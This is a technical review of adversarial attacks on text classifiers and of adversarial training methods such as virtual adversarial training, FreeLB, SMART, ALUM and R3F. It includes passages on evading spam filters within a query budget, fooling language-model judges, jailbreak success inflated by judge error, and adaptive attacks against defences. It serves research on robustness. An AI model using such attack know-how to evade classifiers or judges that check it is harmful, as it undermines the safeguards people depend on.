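Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and an attack flips 60 of those 90. The classifier's accuracy under attack is 30%, and the attack success rate is 60/90, or 67%. If a researcher also counts the ten inputs that the classifier got wrong from the start as successes, the rate becomes 70%. Dividing the 60 flips by all 100 inputs gives 60%. All three rates describe the same attack, so a success rate means little unless the researcher says which inputs it covers. Wang and colleagues divided by the number of inputs that the model had classified correctly.

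A sample of 100 is also small. The usual 95% margin of error for a share $p$ of $n$ inputs is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A measured success rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points on 100 inputs, and just under 3 on 1,000. Many published differences between attacks are smaller than that.

Attacks also differ in search method and constraints, so it is hard to tell which one caused a better result. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* introduces an open-source Python library that many researchers use to run attacks. Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to combine TextFooler's constraints with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. On short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's own search 91.1%. With stricter constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference of about a dozen texts.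 The genetic search had looked much weaker in earlier comparisons because its original constraints were stricter.

For its small advantage, the genetic search used 3,226 queries per text under TextFooler's constraints, compared with 77 for the greedy search. With a limit of 100 queries per text, the greedy search would almost certainly do better.

Chen and colleagues' results on abusive posts and spam show the effect of a query budget even more clearly. They tested their own attack, ROCKET, which makes random typing errors and adds distracting words.

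| Attack | Abusive posts: success (%) | Queries | Spam emails: success (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4 | 78 | 0.2 | 962 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8 | 139 | 2.2 | 4,336 |
| ROCKET | 72.4 | 19 | 1.1 | 60 |

BERT-Attack had twice ROCKET's success rate on spam. But if the average query counts include failed attempts, a spammer with 100,000 queries could use BERT-Attack on about 23 emails and would probably get none or one through. With ROCKET, the spammer could try about 1,660 emails and get about 18 through.

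### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a language model whether an altered text means the same as the original. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares such a judge with two human annotators on 150 examples. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.64 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.63. If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.64 means agreement in 82% of cases.

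On these examples, the model's judgments were about as good as another person's. The result also shows that people often disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing, which limits how precise any success rate based on meaning can be.

When the target is a chat model, researchers also use a language model to judge whether its answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares these judges with human labels and finds that their performance can fall to near chance when the attack, the target model or the topic differs from those used to validate them. Such errors inflate reported success rates, especially for Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variants of a request and needs only one to work. Suppose a judge mislabels 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent. After 100 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.98^{100}$,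 or 87%.

Judge models can also be attacked. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives an example in which a very small change to a text raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. The paper tests ten judge models, and no model family was consistently robust. When an attack searches for high scores from a judge, people therefore need to check at least a sample of the results.

### Attacks designed for the defence

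A low success rate can also mean that the attack was badly suited to the defence. Suppose a classifier scores a review 3 for positive and 1 for negative. A softmax turns these scores into 88% confidence in "positive". If deleting a word lowers the first score to 2, confidence drops to 73%, and TextFooler ranks the word as important. Now suppose the developer multiplies all scores by ten. Confidence starts above 99.99% and stays there after the deletion, so if the service rounds its output to whole percentages, TextFooler cannot separate important words from unimportant ones. The classifier still gives every text the same label, so every adversarial example still works. The change only makes these examples harder to find, and an attacker who knew about it could switch to a method that needs only labels.

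Testing a defence requires adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. An ordinary attack shows only whether the defence stops someone who doesn't know it is there.

Hauser and colleagues' own defence illustrates the problem. They trained BERT on texts with randomly substituted synonyms. Then they made eight copies of each text to be classified, replaced 40% of the words in each copy with random near-synonyms (leaving very common words unchanged), and added up BERT's scores for the copies. TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 85% to 52% with the training alone and to 4% with both steps.

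TextFooler had searched against BERT without the second step, the random replacements. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so its texts may be only just on the wrong side of the boundary, where a random change can easily push them back. Even hiding 5% of the words at random restored the correct label for up to 63% of successful attacks on AG News. An attacker who could query the complete system would keep changing words until the wrong label survived the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues expected such an attack to remain difficult but left testing it to future work.

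## Why does training on perturbed embeddings make recurrent classifiers more accurate?

In 2016, Miyato and colleagues trained LSTM text classifiers on perturbed word embeddings and found that the classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary text. On IMDB film reviews, the test error fell from 7.39% to 5.91%, or 370 fewer errors in 25,000 reviews. They wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" and did not report accuracy under attack. Other groups have since confirmed the gain on ordinary text, but the reason for it is less certain.

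### The adversarial loss

Miyato and colleagues first trained an LSTM and its embeddings to predict the next word in labelled and unlabelled texts. They then added a small output network and trained the whole model to classify. Their baseline classifier had the same pretraining and also used dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in the embeddings to zero during training. Any gain from adversarial training was therefore in addition to the effects of pretraining and dropout.

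For $N$ labelled reviews, adversarial training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(y_n \mid s_n;\theta) + \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_n;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $s_n$ holds the embeddings of review $n$, $y_n$ is its label, and $r_n$ is the perturbation of length $\epsilon$ computed with one gradient step. Training treats $r_n$ as a constant when updating the parameters $\theta$.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the original review and 0.60 on the perturbed one. The loss on the original is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05, so ordinary training would hardly change the parameters further. The loss on the perturbed review is $-\ln 0.60$, or about 0.51, so training on it continues to change the model until the probability is also high for inputs near the review.

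### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

A model could lower the adversarial loss without becoming less sensitive to wording. If training multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the weights applied to them by 100, all predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of length 5 would have a hundredth of its former effect.

To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalized the embeddings:

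$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The mean and variance are averages over the vocabulary, weighted by how often each word occurs in the training texts. Normalizing with them gives each of the 256 numbers in an IMDB embedding a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A typical embedding then has a length of about $\sqrt{256} = 16$, and the concatenated embeddings of an average 239-word review have a length of about 247. A perturbation budget of 5, which worked well in the paper's tests, is about 2% of that length.

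Normalization did not make the baseline more accurate, as its error was 7.33% without normalization and 7.39% with it. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, left normalization out because it lowered accuracy in their early experiments, and adversarial training still helped. They did not report how long their embeddings became, but their result suggests that embeddings don't always grow enough without normalization to cancel the benefit of adversarial training.

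### Training on reviews without labels

The adversarial loss requires a correct label, but IMDB also includes 50,000 reviews without one. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had introduced a version that compares the model's prediction on the perturbed input with its own prediction on the original. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

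$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s+r)\big] = \sum_y p(y\mid s)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid s)}{p(y\mid s+r)}$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and perturbed predictions, which is zero when they agree and grows as they move apart. If the perturbation lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.70, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.3)$, or about 0.12. Training treats the original prediction as fixed, so the penalty pulls the perturbed prediction towards it.

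The perturbation $r$ should make this divergence as large as possible within the budget. The divergence has its minimum at $r = 0$, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to find $r$. The method instead computes the gradient at $s + d$, where $d$ is a small random vector, and uses a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of that gradient.

With two labels, a short calculation shows why one gradient is enough. Let $p$ be the probability of "positive" and let $a$ be the gradient of the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with respect to the embeddings. For a small perturbation,

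$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(a\cdot r)^2$$

Only movement along $a$ changes the divergence, so the gradient at almost any random starting point lies along $a$. Suppose $a$ is (0.8, −0.3), the budget is 0.5 and the random vector $d$ points along (0, 1). Since $a\cdot d$ is negative, the gradient points along (−0.8, 0.3) and the perturbation is (−0.47, 0.18). If $d$ pointed along (1, 0) instead, the perturbation would be (0.47, −0.18), which changes the prediction in the opposite direction.

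The ordinary adversarial perturbation lies on the same line as the virtual one, but always points towards the wrong label. The two methods should therefore have similar effects on labelled reviews, and the main advantage of virtual adversarial training should be that it can also use unlabelled text.

With more than two labels, the divergence can change in several directions, and one gradient may miss the direction that increases it most. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) repeated the gradient calculation on CIFAR10 photographs, using each result as the next starting direction. Test error was 14.18% with one gradient, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four, so the extra steps did not help. With one gradient, the method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

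### What the film-review tests found

Sato and colleagues reimplemented the LSTM method, and Sachan and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each review forwards and backwards. The table shows all three groups' percentage error rates on the IMDB test set.

| Training | Miyato and colleagues | Sato and colleagues | Sachan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39 | 7.05 | 6.43 |
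| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20 | 6.74 | not reported |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled | 6.78 | 6.44 | not reported |
| Adversarial, labelled | 6.21 | 6.12 | 5.96 |
| Virtual adversarial, labelled | not reported | not reported | 5.98 |
| Virtual adversarial, labelled and unlabelled | 5.91 | 5.69 | 5.52 |

An error rate near 6% on 25,000 reviews has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The gains from adversarial training are larger than that in all three columns. Sachan and colleagues' results also agree with the two-label calculation, because adversarial and virtual adversarial training differed by only five reviews on labelled reviews.

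Adversarial training helped less where ordinary training had worked better. The gain was 1.18 points for Miyato and colleagues, 0.93 for Sato and colleagues, and 0.47 for Sachan and colleagues. The models differ in other ways, but this pattern suggests that better ordinary training can also provide some of the benefit.

Miyato and colleagues also used virtual adversarial training to reduce error on other datasets. It fell from 6.24% to 5.54% on Amazon reviews of electronics, from 7.40% to 7.05% on Reuters news topics and, without unlabelled text, from 0.90% to 0.76% on Wikipedia categories. In a student project, *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, Zhang and Yang (2017) reported that adversarial training also improved convolutional networks by 0.1 to 0.4 points on six tasks, although some of these gains are too small to mean much.

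### Why random noise does less

Training on noisy inputs is an old way to reduce overfitting. Miyato and colleagues called it a common misconception that adversarial training is just a version of this that takes more computation. As a control, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with random ones, and every adversarial method beat every noise method on IMDB.

An adversarial perturbation changes the loss much more than random noise of the same length because the embeddings have many dimensions. A small perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient $g$ of the loss raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|$. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically changes the loss by only about $\epsilon\|g\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. An average IMDB review has 239 × 256, or about 61,000, embedding numbers.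 The square root of that is about 247, so random noise typically changes the loss by about 1/250 as much as an adversarial perturbation.

Noise still lowered the error, especially with unlabelled reviews. One reason is that when the loss is curved, the increases and decreases that noise causes don't cancel exactly. Miyato and colleagues wrote in 2017 that noise penalizes the sum of the curvatures in all directions, while virtual adversarial training penalizes only the largest. Suppose the divergence has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in each of 99 others. A random perturbation of length 1 raises the divergence by about 0.1 on average, while the worst perturbation raises it by 5.

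Random perturbations also make each training update less consistent, which could explain their weaker results. The 2017 paper tested this on MNIST digits by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update, which made the updates about as consistent as those of virtual adversarial training. Random perturbations still gave worse results, even with a tuned weight on the noise penalty. This is good evidence that the choice of perturbation direction matters, at least for images.

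Sato and colleagues' controls support the same conclusion for text. Moving embeddings towards randomly chosen neighbouring words gave an error of 6.69%, hardly better than the 6.74% from random noise. Using the gradient to weight the neighbours lowered the error to 6.08%.

The perturbation may not need to move every word, though. In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) kept only the largest word perturbations in each review and pointed each one towards a single neighbouring word. They reported little or no loss of accuracy compared with perturbing every word. They had worried that moving every word could change a review's correct label, so that the model would train on a wrong one.

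### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

Virtual adversarial training alone made a classifier worse on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film-review snippets averaging 20 words. Miyato and colleagues trained on 9,596 of these snippets and on the short reviews from a set of 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. The baseline error was 17.9%. Adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%, virtual adversarial training alone raised it to 19.1%, and both losses together gave 16.6%.

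Miyato and colleagues guessed that the loss on unlabelled text had overwhelmed the loss on the few short labelled snippets, so the model learned to resist perturbations but became worse at predicting the correct label. The good result with both losses fits this guess, because the adversarial loss gives the labels more influence. Reducing the weight of the virtual adversarial loss would have tested the guess directly, but they reported no such run.

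When Sato and colleagues repeated the experiment with unlabelled text from the same Amazon collection, virtual adversarial training lowered the error from 17.36% to 14.26%. The original failure therefore probably depended on details of the training and not on the dataset alone. The test set has only 1,066 snippets, so the original 1.2-point rise in error amounts to about 13 snippets. But Miyato and colleagues repeated the test on five random splits, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

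### What happened to "good" and "bad"

Pretraining gives opposites such as "good" and "bad" similar embeddings. In the baseline classifier, "bad" was still the third-nearest neighbour of "good" after training on sentiment labels. It was sixth with random noise, 19th with adversarial training and 21st with virtual adversarial training. Similarly, "good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad".

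Miyato and colleagues explained that adversarial training prevents a small change from reversing the meaning of a sentence, which forces words such as "good" and "bad" apart. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between these two words rose from 0.361 to 0.463. But if both embeddings have the typical length of 16, even a cosine distance of 0.361 corresponds to a straight-line distance of about 13.6, well beyond a perturbation budget of 5. The perturbation could therefore move "good" part of the way towards "bad" but could not replace one with the other.

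Words with similar sentiment moved closer together. The cosine distances from "great" to its 15 nearest neighbours ranged from 0.244 to 0.399 with the baseline and noise methods, and from 0.159 to 0.331 with the adversarial methods. The weaker word "good" dropped from third to 15th among those neighbours after virtual adversarial training.

### Smoothness or better word vectors?

The change in the embeddings could be a cause or a side effect of the higher accuracy. Sachan and colleagues found that word vectors matter a great deal, since letting training adjust the pretrained embeddings instead of keeping them fixed lowered their ordinary classifier's error from 8.17% to 6.43%. But ordinary training alone removed "bad" from the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in their model. Adversarial training lowered the error further, so separating this pair of words can't account for the whole gain.

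Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from the embeddings by training a classifier adversarially with its embeddings fixed, or by putting adversarially trained embeddings into an ordinary classifier. None of these studies reports either test. The evidence consists of lists of neighbours for a few words, which were chosen because their meaning is closely tied to the labels.

The other explanation is that training on perturbed embeddings makes the model smoother, meaning its predictions change less between nearby inputs. This would also explain why unlabelled text helps. If a prediction can't change quickly near any review, the boundary between positive and negative has to run through regions with few reviews. The 2017 paper illustrates this with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. The boundary initially cut through groups of similar points, and virtual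 adversarial training moved it away from them.

The learning curves also fit this explanation. In Miyato and colleagues' IMDB tests, the baseline and the adversarially trained classifier both began to overfit late in training, while the classifier trained with virtual adversarial loss on unlabelled reviews did not. The adversarially trained classifier even overfitted the task of resisting perturbations, because it was trained on perturbed versions of only the labelled reviews.

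However, smoothness alone doesn't make a classifier accurate. A classifier that gives every review a 50% chance of being positive is perfectly smooth but useless. Miyato and colleagues made a similar point in 2015 with toy datasets of 16 training points. Dropout, random noise and a penalty on large weights could all make the model very smooth by flattening it everywhere, but this made it less accurate. Virtual adversarial training worked better because it smoothed the model near the data, in the direction where the prediction changed fastest. If Miyato and colleagues' guess about the Rotten Tomatoes classifier is right, it became both smoother and less accurate.

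The evidence favours smoothing near the data as the main explanation, and better word vectors may be one way that smoothing improves accuracy. The noise comparisons are controlled tests of whether the direction of the perturbation matters, while the evidence from word neighbours only describes the trained models.

### Mixing several objectives

Sachan and colleagues got much lower error rates by combining four losses: the ordinary loss, the adversarial loss, the virtual adversarial loss and entropy minimization, which rewards confident predictions. Entropy falls from 0.69 for a prediction of 50% to 0.20 for one of 95%. The entropy loss needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled reviews.

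Training on labelled reviews with entropy minimization alone gave an error of 6.46%, about the same as the 6.43% from ordinary training. Adding unlabelled reviews lowered the error to 5.78%. Virtual adversarial training had an error of 5.52%. Combining it with entropy minimization lowered the error to 4.47%, and adding the adversarial loss lowered it to 4.32%.

Entropy minimization and virtual adversarial training, the two losses on unlabelled text, seem to correct each other's weaknesses. Entropy minimization alone made the classifier very confident even when wrong, while virtual adversarial training gave less extreme predictions when the classifier was wrong. Training with all the losses at once was important, since averaging the predictions of separately trained models gave a higher error, 5.2%.

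The 4.32% figure has a serious limitation because Sachan and colleagues used the texts of the test reviews, without their labels, as unlabelled training data. A classifier applied to new reviews doesn't have this advantage. Miyato and colleagues used IMDB's separate set of unlabelled reviews, so the two groups' best results aren't directly comparable.

Sachan and colleagues found that the benefit of adding unlabelled reviews levelled off at about 25,000, the same as the number of labelled reviews, and that accuracy dropped sharply when they added more. The combined method took about 45 passes through the data at 20 minutes each, or 15 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 15 minutes for ordinary training.

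By then, better pretraining was giving similar accuracy. ULMFiT, a 2018 method that fine-tunes a pretrained three-layer LSTM, had an error rate of 4.60% on IMDB. Pretrained transformers such as BERT then replaced LSTMs as the standard starting point for text classifiers. Developers can now also ask a general-purpose language model for a label without training a classifier.

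## How is adversarial training adapted to pretrained transformers?

Miyato and colleagues trained their LSTM with one gradient step per perturbation. PGD finds stronger perturbations by taking $K$ steps, but even three steps make training take about four times as much computation. This is a serious problem for a model like RoBERTa-large, which has 356 million parameters. In 2019, researchers began looking for ways to reduce the computation adversarial training requires when fine-tuning such models.

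### FreeLB step by step

A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD uses only the embedding gradient while it searches for a perturbation. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", to use both. For each batch of training texts, it works as follows:

1. Add a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ to the embeddings.
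2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and add the parameter gradient, divided by $K$, to a running total.
3. Move the perturbation a step of length $\alpha$ along the embedding gradient, and project it back if it has left the budget.
4. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the parameters once, using the total.

The parameter update therefore uses the average

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

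This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, in which every text appears with $K$ different perturbations. "Free" means that the extra parameter gradients require almost no computation beyond the passes that PGD already makes. FreeLB with three rounds still takes about three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

The settings for RTE, the GLUE task of judging whether one sentence implies another, show how far the perturbation moves. The budget is 0.15, the step size is 0.03 and $K$ is 3. The random start typically has a length of $0.15/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.087. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so one step brings the length to $\sqrt{0.087^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.092$. A second step in the same direction brings it to about 0.105. The algorithm then computes a third step, but the loop ends before any pass uses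 it.

By this estimate, the perturbation never reaches its budget. The same is true for the settings on all nine GLUE tasks, so the budget mainly controls the size of the random initial perturbation. On five of the tasks, $K$ is only 2, so half of each parameter update comes from random noise and the other half from a one-step attack.

### Stale gradients and dropout

FreeAT, an earlier method for images, saves more computation by updating the parameters after every step of the perturbation. It needs about as many passes as ordinary training, but each perturbation is slightly out of date. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on the word "dull", and the attack moves that word's embedding. The parameter update then makes the classifier rely less on "dull", so another word may now be the weak point, but the next pass still uses the perturbation aimed at "dull". The parameters are also out of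 date, because their last update responded to the previous perturbation.

FreeLB avoids these stale gradients by holding the parameters fixed until all $K$ rounds are over. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with FreeAT, PGD and FreeLB, using the same step size and number of steps for each. The median scores on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, were 68.8 with FreeAT, 69.7 with PGD and 71.1 with FreeLB.

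Dropout causes a similar difficulty. If it zeroed a new random set of activations on every pass, each step of the attack would follow the loss gradient of a different network. FreeLB therefore draws one set per batch and keeps it for all $K$ rounds. On RTE, FreeLB raised the median score from 85.61 to 87.14 with changing sets and to 88.13 with a fixed set. On CoLA, it raised the median from 67.57 to 69.31 with changing sets and to 71.12 with a fixed set.

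### Gains and the spread between runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice can give noticeably different scores, because the random seed changes the order of the training texts and the starting values of the new output layer. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. The table gives their median scores on the development sets, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

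| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 67.57 (1.30) | 71.12 (0.90) | 3.55 |
| RTE (implication) | 85.61 (1.67) | 88.13 (1.21) | 2.52 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 90.69 (0.54) | 91.42 (0.72) | 0.73 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.08) | 0.47 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 |

If the standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of

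$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{5}}$$

The standard error is 0.71 for CoLA and 0.10 for STS-B, so both gains are about five standard errors. The gain is 2.7 standard errors on RTE, 1.8 on MRPC and 1.4 on SST-2. Medians of five runs are somewhat noisier than averages, so the gains on MRPC and SST-2 could easily be chance. RTE's development set has only 277 sentence pairs, so its gain of 2.52 points amounts to seven pairs.

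One of the five PGD runs on STS-B and one of the five FreeAT runs on RTE did not converge. The median of five runs does not show a single failure, but a developer who trains only once might get a failed model.

The budget, step size and number of steps also differed from task to task. If Zhu and colleagues chose these settings by their development scores, as researchers usually do, the development gains are somewhat too high. On GLUE's test server, which is a better check, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. RTE and CoLA, which have only 2,500 and 8,500 training examples, account for about two-thirds of that increase, and the MRPC score fell.

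With FreeLB, RoBERTa-large's overall GLUE score rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Both scores come from ensembles of several models (seven per task for FreeLB). The 0.3-point gain is small, and there is no measure of spread to compare it with. Both scores were above the 87.1 listed for humans, so GLUE had little room left to show improvement.

Zhu and colleagues expected FreeLB to improve accuracy by making the model smoother, and they measured smoothness by using PGD to find the largest increase in loss near each example. Models trained with FreeLB had the smallest median increase on RTE, CoLA and MRPC. But smoother models were not always more accurate. On MRPC, the FreeLB model was smoother than the ordinary one but slightly less accurate (91.17% against 91.67%). On CoLA, the loss of the model trained with PGD rose 21 times as much as the ordinary model's, yet its score was higher (70.84 against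 69.91). These are too few models to rule out smoothness as a cause of better accuracy.

### Keeping predictions and parameters close

FreeLB trains the model to give the correct label to perturbed text. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead penalized changes in the model's own prediction, as in virtual adversarial training, and added a second penalty on large changes to the model. For each text, their method in effect minimizes

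$$L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell_s\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,f_\theta(X)\big) + \mu\,\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X),\,f_{\tilde\theta}(X)\big)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the embeddings, and $\ell_s$ is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. If the probability of a positive label is 0.90 for the original text and 0.70 for the perturbed one, the two divergences are 0.12 and 0.15, so $\ell_s$ is 0.27.

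The last term applies the same measure to unperturbed text, comparing the current model with $\tilde\theta$, a running average of its earlier parameters. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can quickly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, and this term slows the change.

SMART raised RoBERTa-large's development score from 86.6 to 92.0 on RTE and from 90.2 to 91.1 on MNLI. Jiang and colleagues removed each penalty in turn from a version based on BERT-base to see which part was responsible for the gains.

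| Training | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| Both penalties | 85.6 | 91.7 | 71.2 |
| Limit on model changes only | 84.8 | 91.3 | 70.8 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 85.4 | 91.6 | 71.2 |

On MNLI and QNLI (which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question), most of the gain depends on the smoothness penalty. On RTE, either penalty alone gives nearly all of the 7.7-point gain. The difference between scores of 70.8 and 71.2 is a single sentence pair. SMART's largest improvement on BERT-base therefore hardly depended on adversarial perturbations, and any method that keeps fine-tuning from going wrong on a small dataset might have produced it.

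SMART's perturbations were also tiny, changing each number by at most 0.00001. RoBERTa-large uses 1,024 numbers per token, so the perturbation to a 25-token text has a length of at most 0.0016, about a hundredth of FreeLB's limit on RTE.

### Adversarial pretraining

Fine-tuning comes after a model has already learned most of what it knows about language. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the smoothness penalty during pretraining as well. Their method, ALUM, minimizes

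$$L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,f_\theta(X)\big)$$

In pretraining, $y$ is a hidden word that the model has to predict. Often several words would fit, such as "good" or "cold" in "the food was ___". The penalty compares the perturbed prediction with the model's own unperturbed prediction, so it doesn't force the model to favor one word. Liu and colleagues found that a large penalty weight $\alpha$ helped pretraining, and they used 10, compared with 1 for fine-tuning.

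Researchers pretrained a BERT-base model on Wikipedia for 500,000 ordinary steps and then 500,000 adversarial ones. Computing each perturbation with one gradient step added two forward passes and one backward pass. Training another BERT-base model for 1.6 million ordinary steps took about the same total time, which implies that an adversarial step took about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one.

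This time-matched model is an important control because longer training also raised scores. After ordinary fine-tuning, the standard BERT scored 88.5 on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a paragraph. The model with longer training scored 89.6 and the ALUM model 90.8. On MNLI, the three scores were 84.5, 85.0 and 85.8. Longer training therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of ALUM's apparent gain on both tests.

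Continuing the pretraining of RoBERTa-large with ALUM raised its MNLI score from 90.2 to 90.9, while continuing it without ALUM raised the score to 90.3. Results on the smaller GLUE tasks were mixed, with RTE rising from 86.6 to 87.3 and STS-B falling from 92.4 to 92.1. Liu and colleagues report no run with random noise in place of the adversarial perturbation, so their results support the smoothness penalty but don't show whether searching for a worst direction helps.

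*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a theoretical result for transformers with simplified attention that classify points drawn from bell-shaped clusters. After adversarial pretraining, a sufficiently deep model of this kind can learn a new task from ordinary examples in its input and approach the best possible robustness. Ordinary pretraining cannot achieve this even with unlimited data. The proof does not cover language models, but it shows a case where the pretraining stage matters.

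### Remembering a perturbation for each token

FreeLB forgets every perturbation after each batch. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, reasoned that a word such as "not" might have a similar weak direction in many sentences. Their method, token-aware virtual adversarial training, keeps a table with one perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a batch, the attack starts from its stored perturbation, and after $K$ steps it stores the new one. (Despite the name, the method trains on the correct labels, as FreeLB does.)

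It also scales each token's perturbation $\eta^i$ by

$$n^i = \frac{\|\eta^i\|}{\max_j \|\eta^j\|}$$

If the longest token perturbation in a sentence has length 0.10, a token whose perturbation has length 0.02 gets a scaling factor of 0.2. This scaling concentrates the attack on the tokens that affect the loss most. The attack also adds a second perturbation, computed for the whole sentence as in FreeLB.

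On the RTE development set, BERT-base scored 63.5 with ordinary training, 70.0 with FreeLB and 74.0 with the token-aware method. The token-aware method scored 73.0 without the stored perturbations and 72.5 without the scaling. Its lead over FreeLB shrank from 4.0 points on the development set to 0.9 on the test server.

Li and Qiu summarize their result as a rise in the GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, but elsewhere they give the starting score as 79.3. Their test scores on eight tasks average 80.0 for BERT, 81.2 for FreeLB and 81.5 for their method. The improvement over FreeLB is therefore about 0.4 points, the same figure they give in their discussion.

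One of Li and Qiu's experiments raises doubts about why their method works. They added the perturbation table learned on RTE to BERT's original embeddings, then fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The RTE score rose from 63.5 to 72.0, so most of the method's gain came without adversarial training in the final run. Tables learned on the paraphrase and grammar tasks also helped, giving 69.0 and 70.0. Li and Qiu concluded that the tables contain general information that improves the word embeddings.

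Alternatively, the baseline of 63.5 may have been unusually poor, so that almost any change would have improved it. The baseline scores are identical to those of Jiang and colleagues on all eight tasks, which suggests that both papers used the same runs. Adding random vectors of the same size to the embeddings would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Li and Qiu do not report such a test.

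### Is the adversarial direction needed?

If the benefit comes from keeping a pretrained model stable during fine-tuning, random noise might be enough. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, tested this idea with a method called R3F, which minimizes

$$L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big) + \lambda\,\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X),\,f_\theta(X+z)\big)$$

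This has the same form as SMART's smoothness penalty, but $z$ is random noise, so no attack has to be computed. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a backward pass takes about two. Ordinary training then takes three units per batch, R3F takes four, and SMART and FreeLB take at least six.

Aghajanyan and colleagues ran R3F and SMART with ten seeds each on three GLUE tasks, and R3F had the higher median and maximum on all three. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the adversarial direction helps, although SMART also limits how much the model changes.

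Their comparison with FreeLB is less fair. On CoLA, they list 71.2 for R3F and 71.1 for FreeLB, but the R3F score is the best of ten runs, while the FreeLB score is Zhu and colleagues' median of five. R3F's median was 70.6. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) later relied on this comparison, leaving out FreeLB and SMART as baselines on the grounds that R3F had outperformed them.

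Better ordinary training also closes part of the gap. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained for longer and corrected a known flaw in the optimizer's setup, the median score for ordinary fine-tuning rose from 66.2 to 68.4 on CoLA and from 84.4 to 89.1 on MRPC.

Aghajanyan et al. attribute R3F's success to preventing "representational collapse", in which fine-tuning for one task destroys general information from pretraining. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentiment classification, froze it, and trained a single new layer on top for each of six other tasks. The frozen models performed better on all six tasks when they had been fine-tuned with R3F, or a variant of it, than with ordinary fine-tuning or SMART. This explanation does not require the perturbation to point in the direction that harms the model most.

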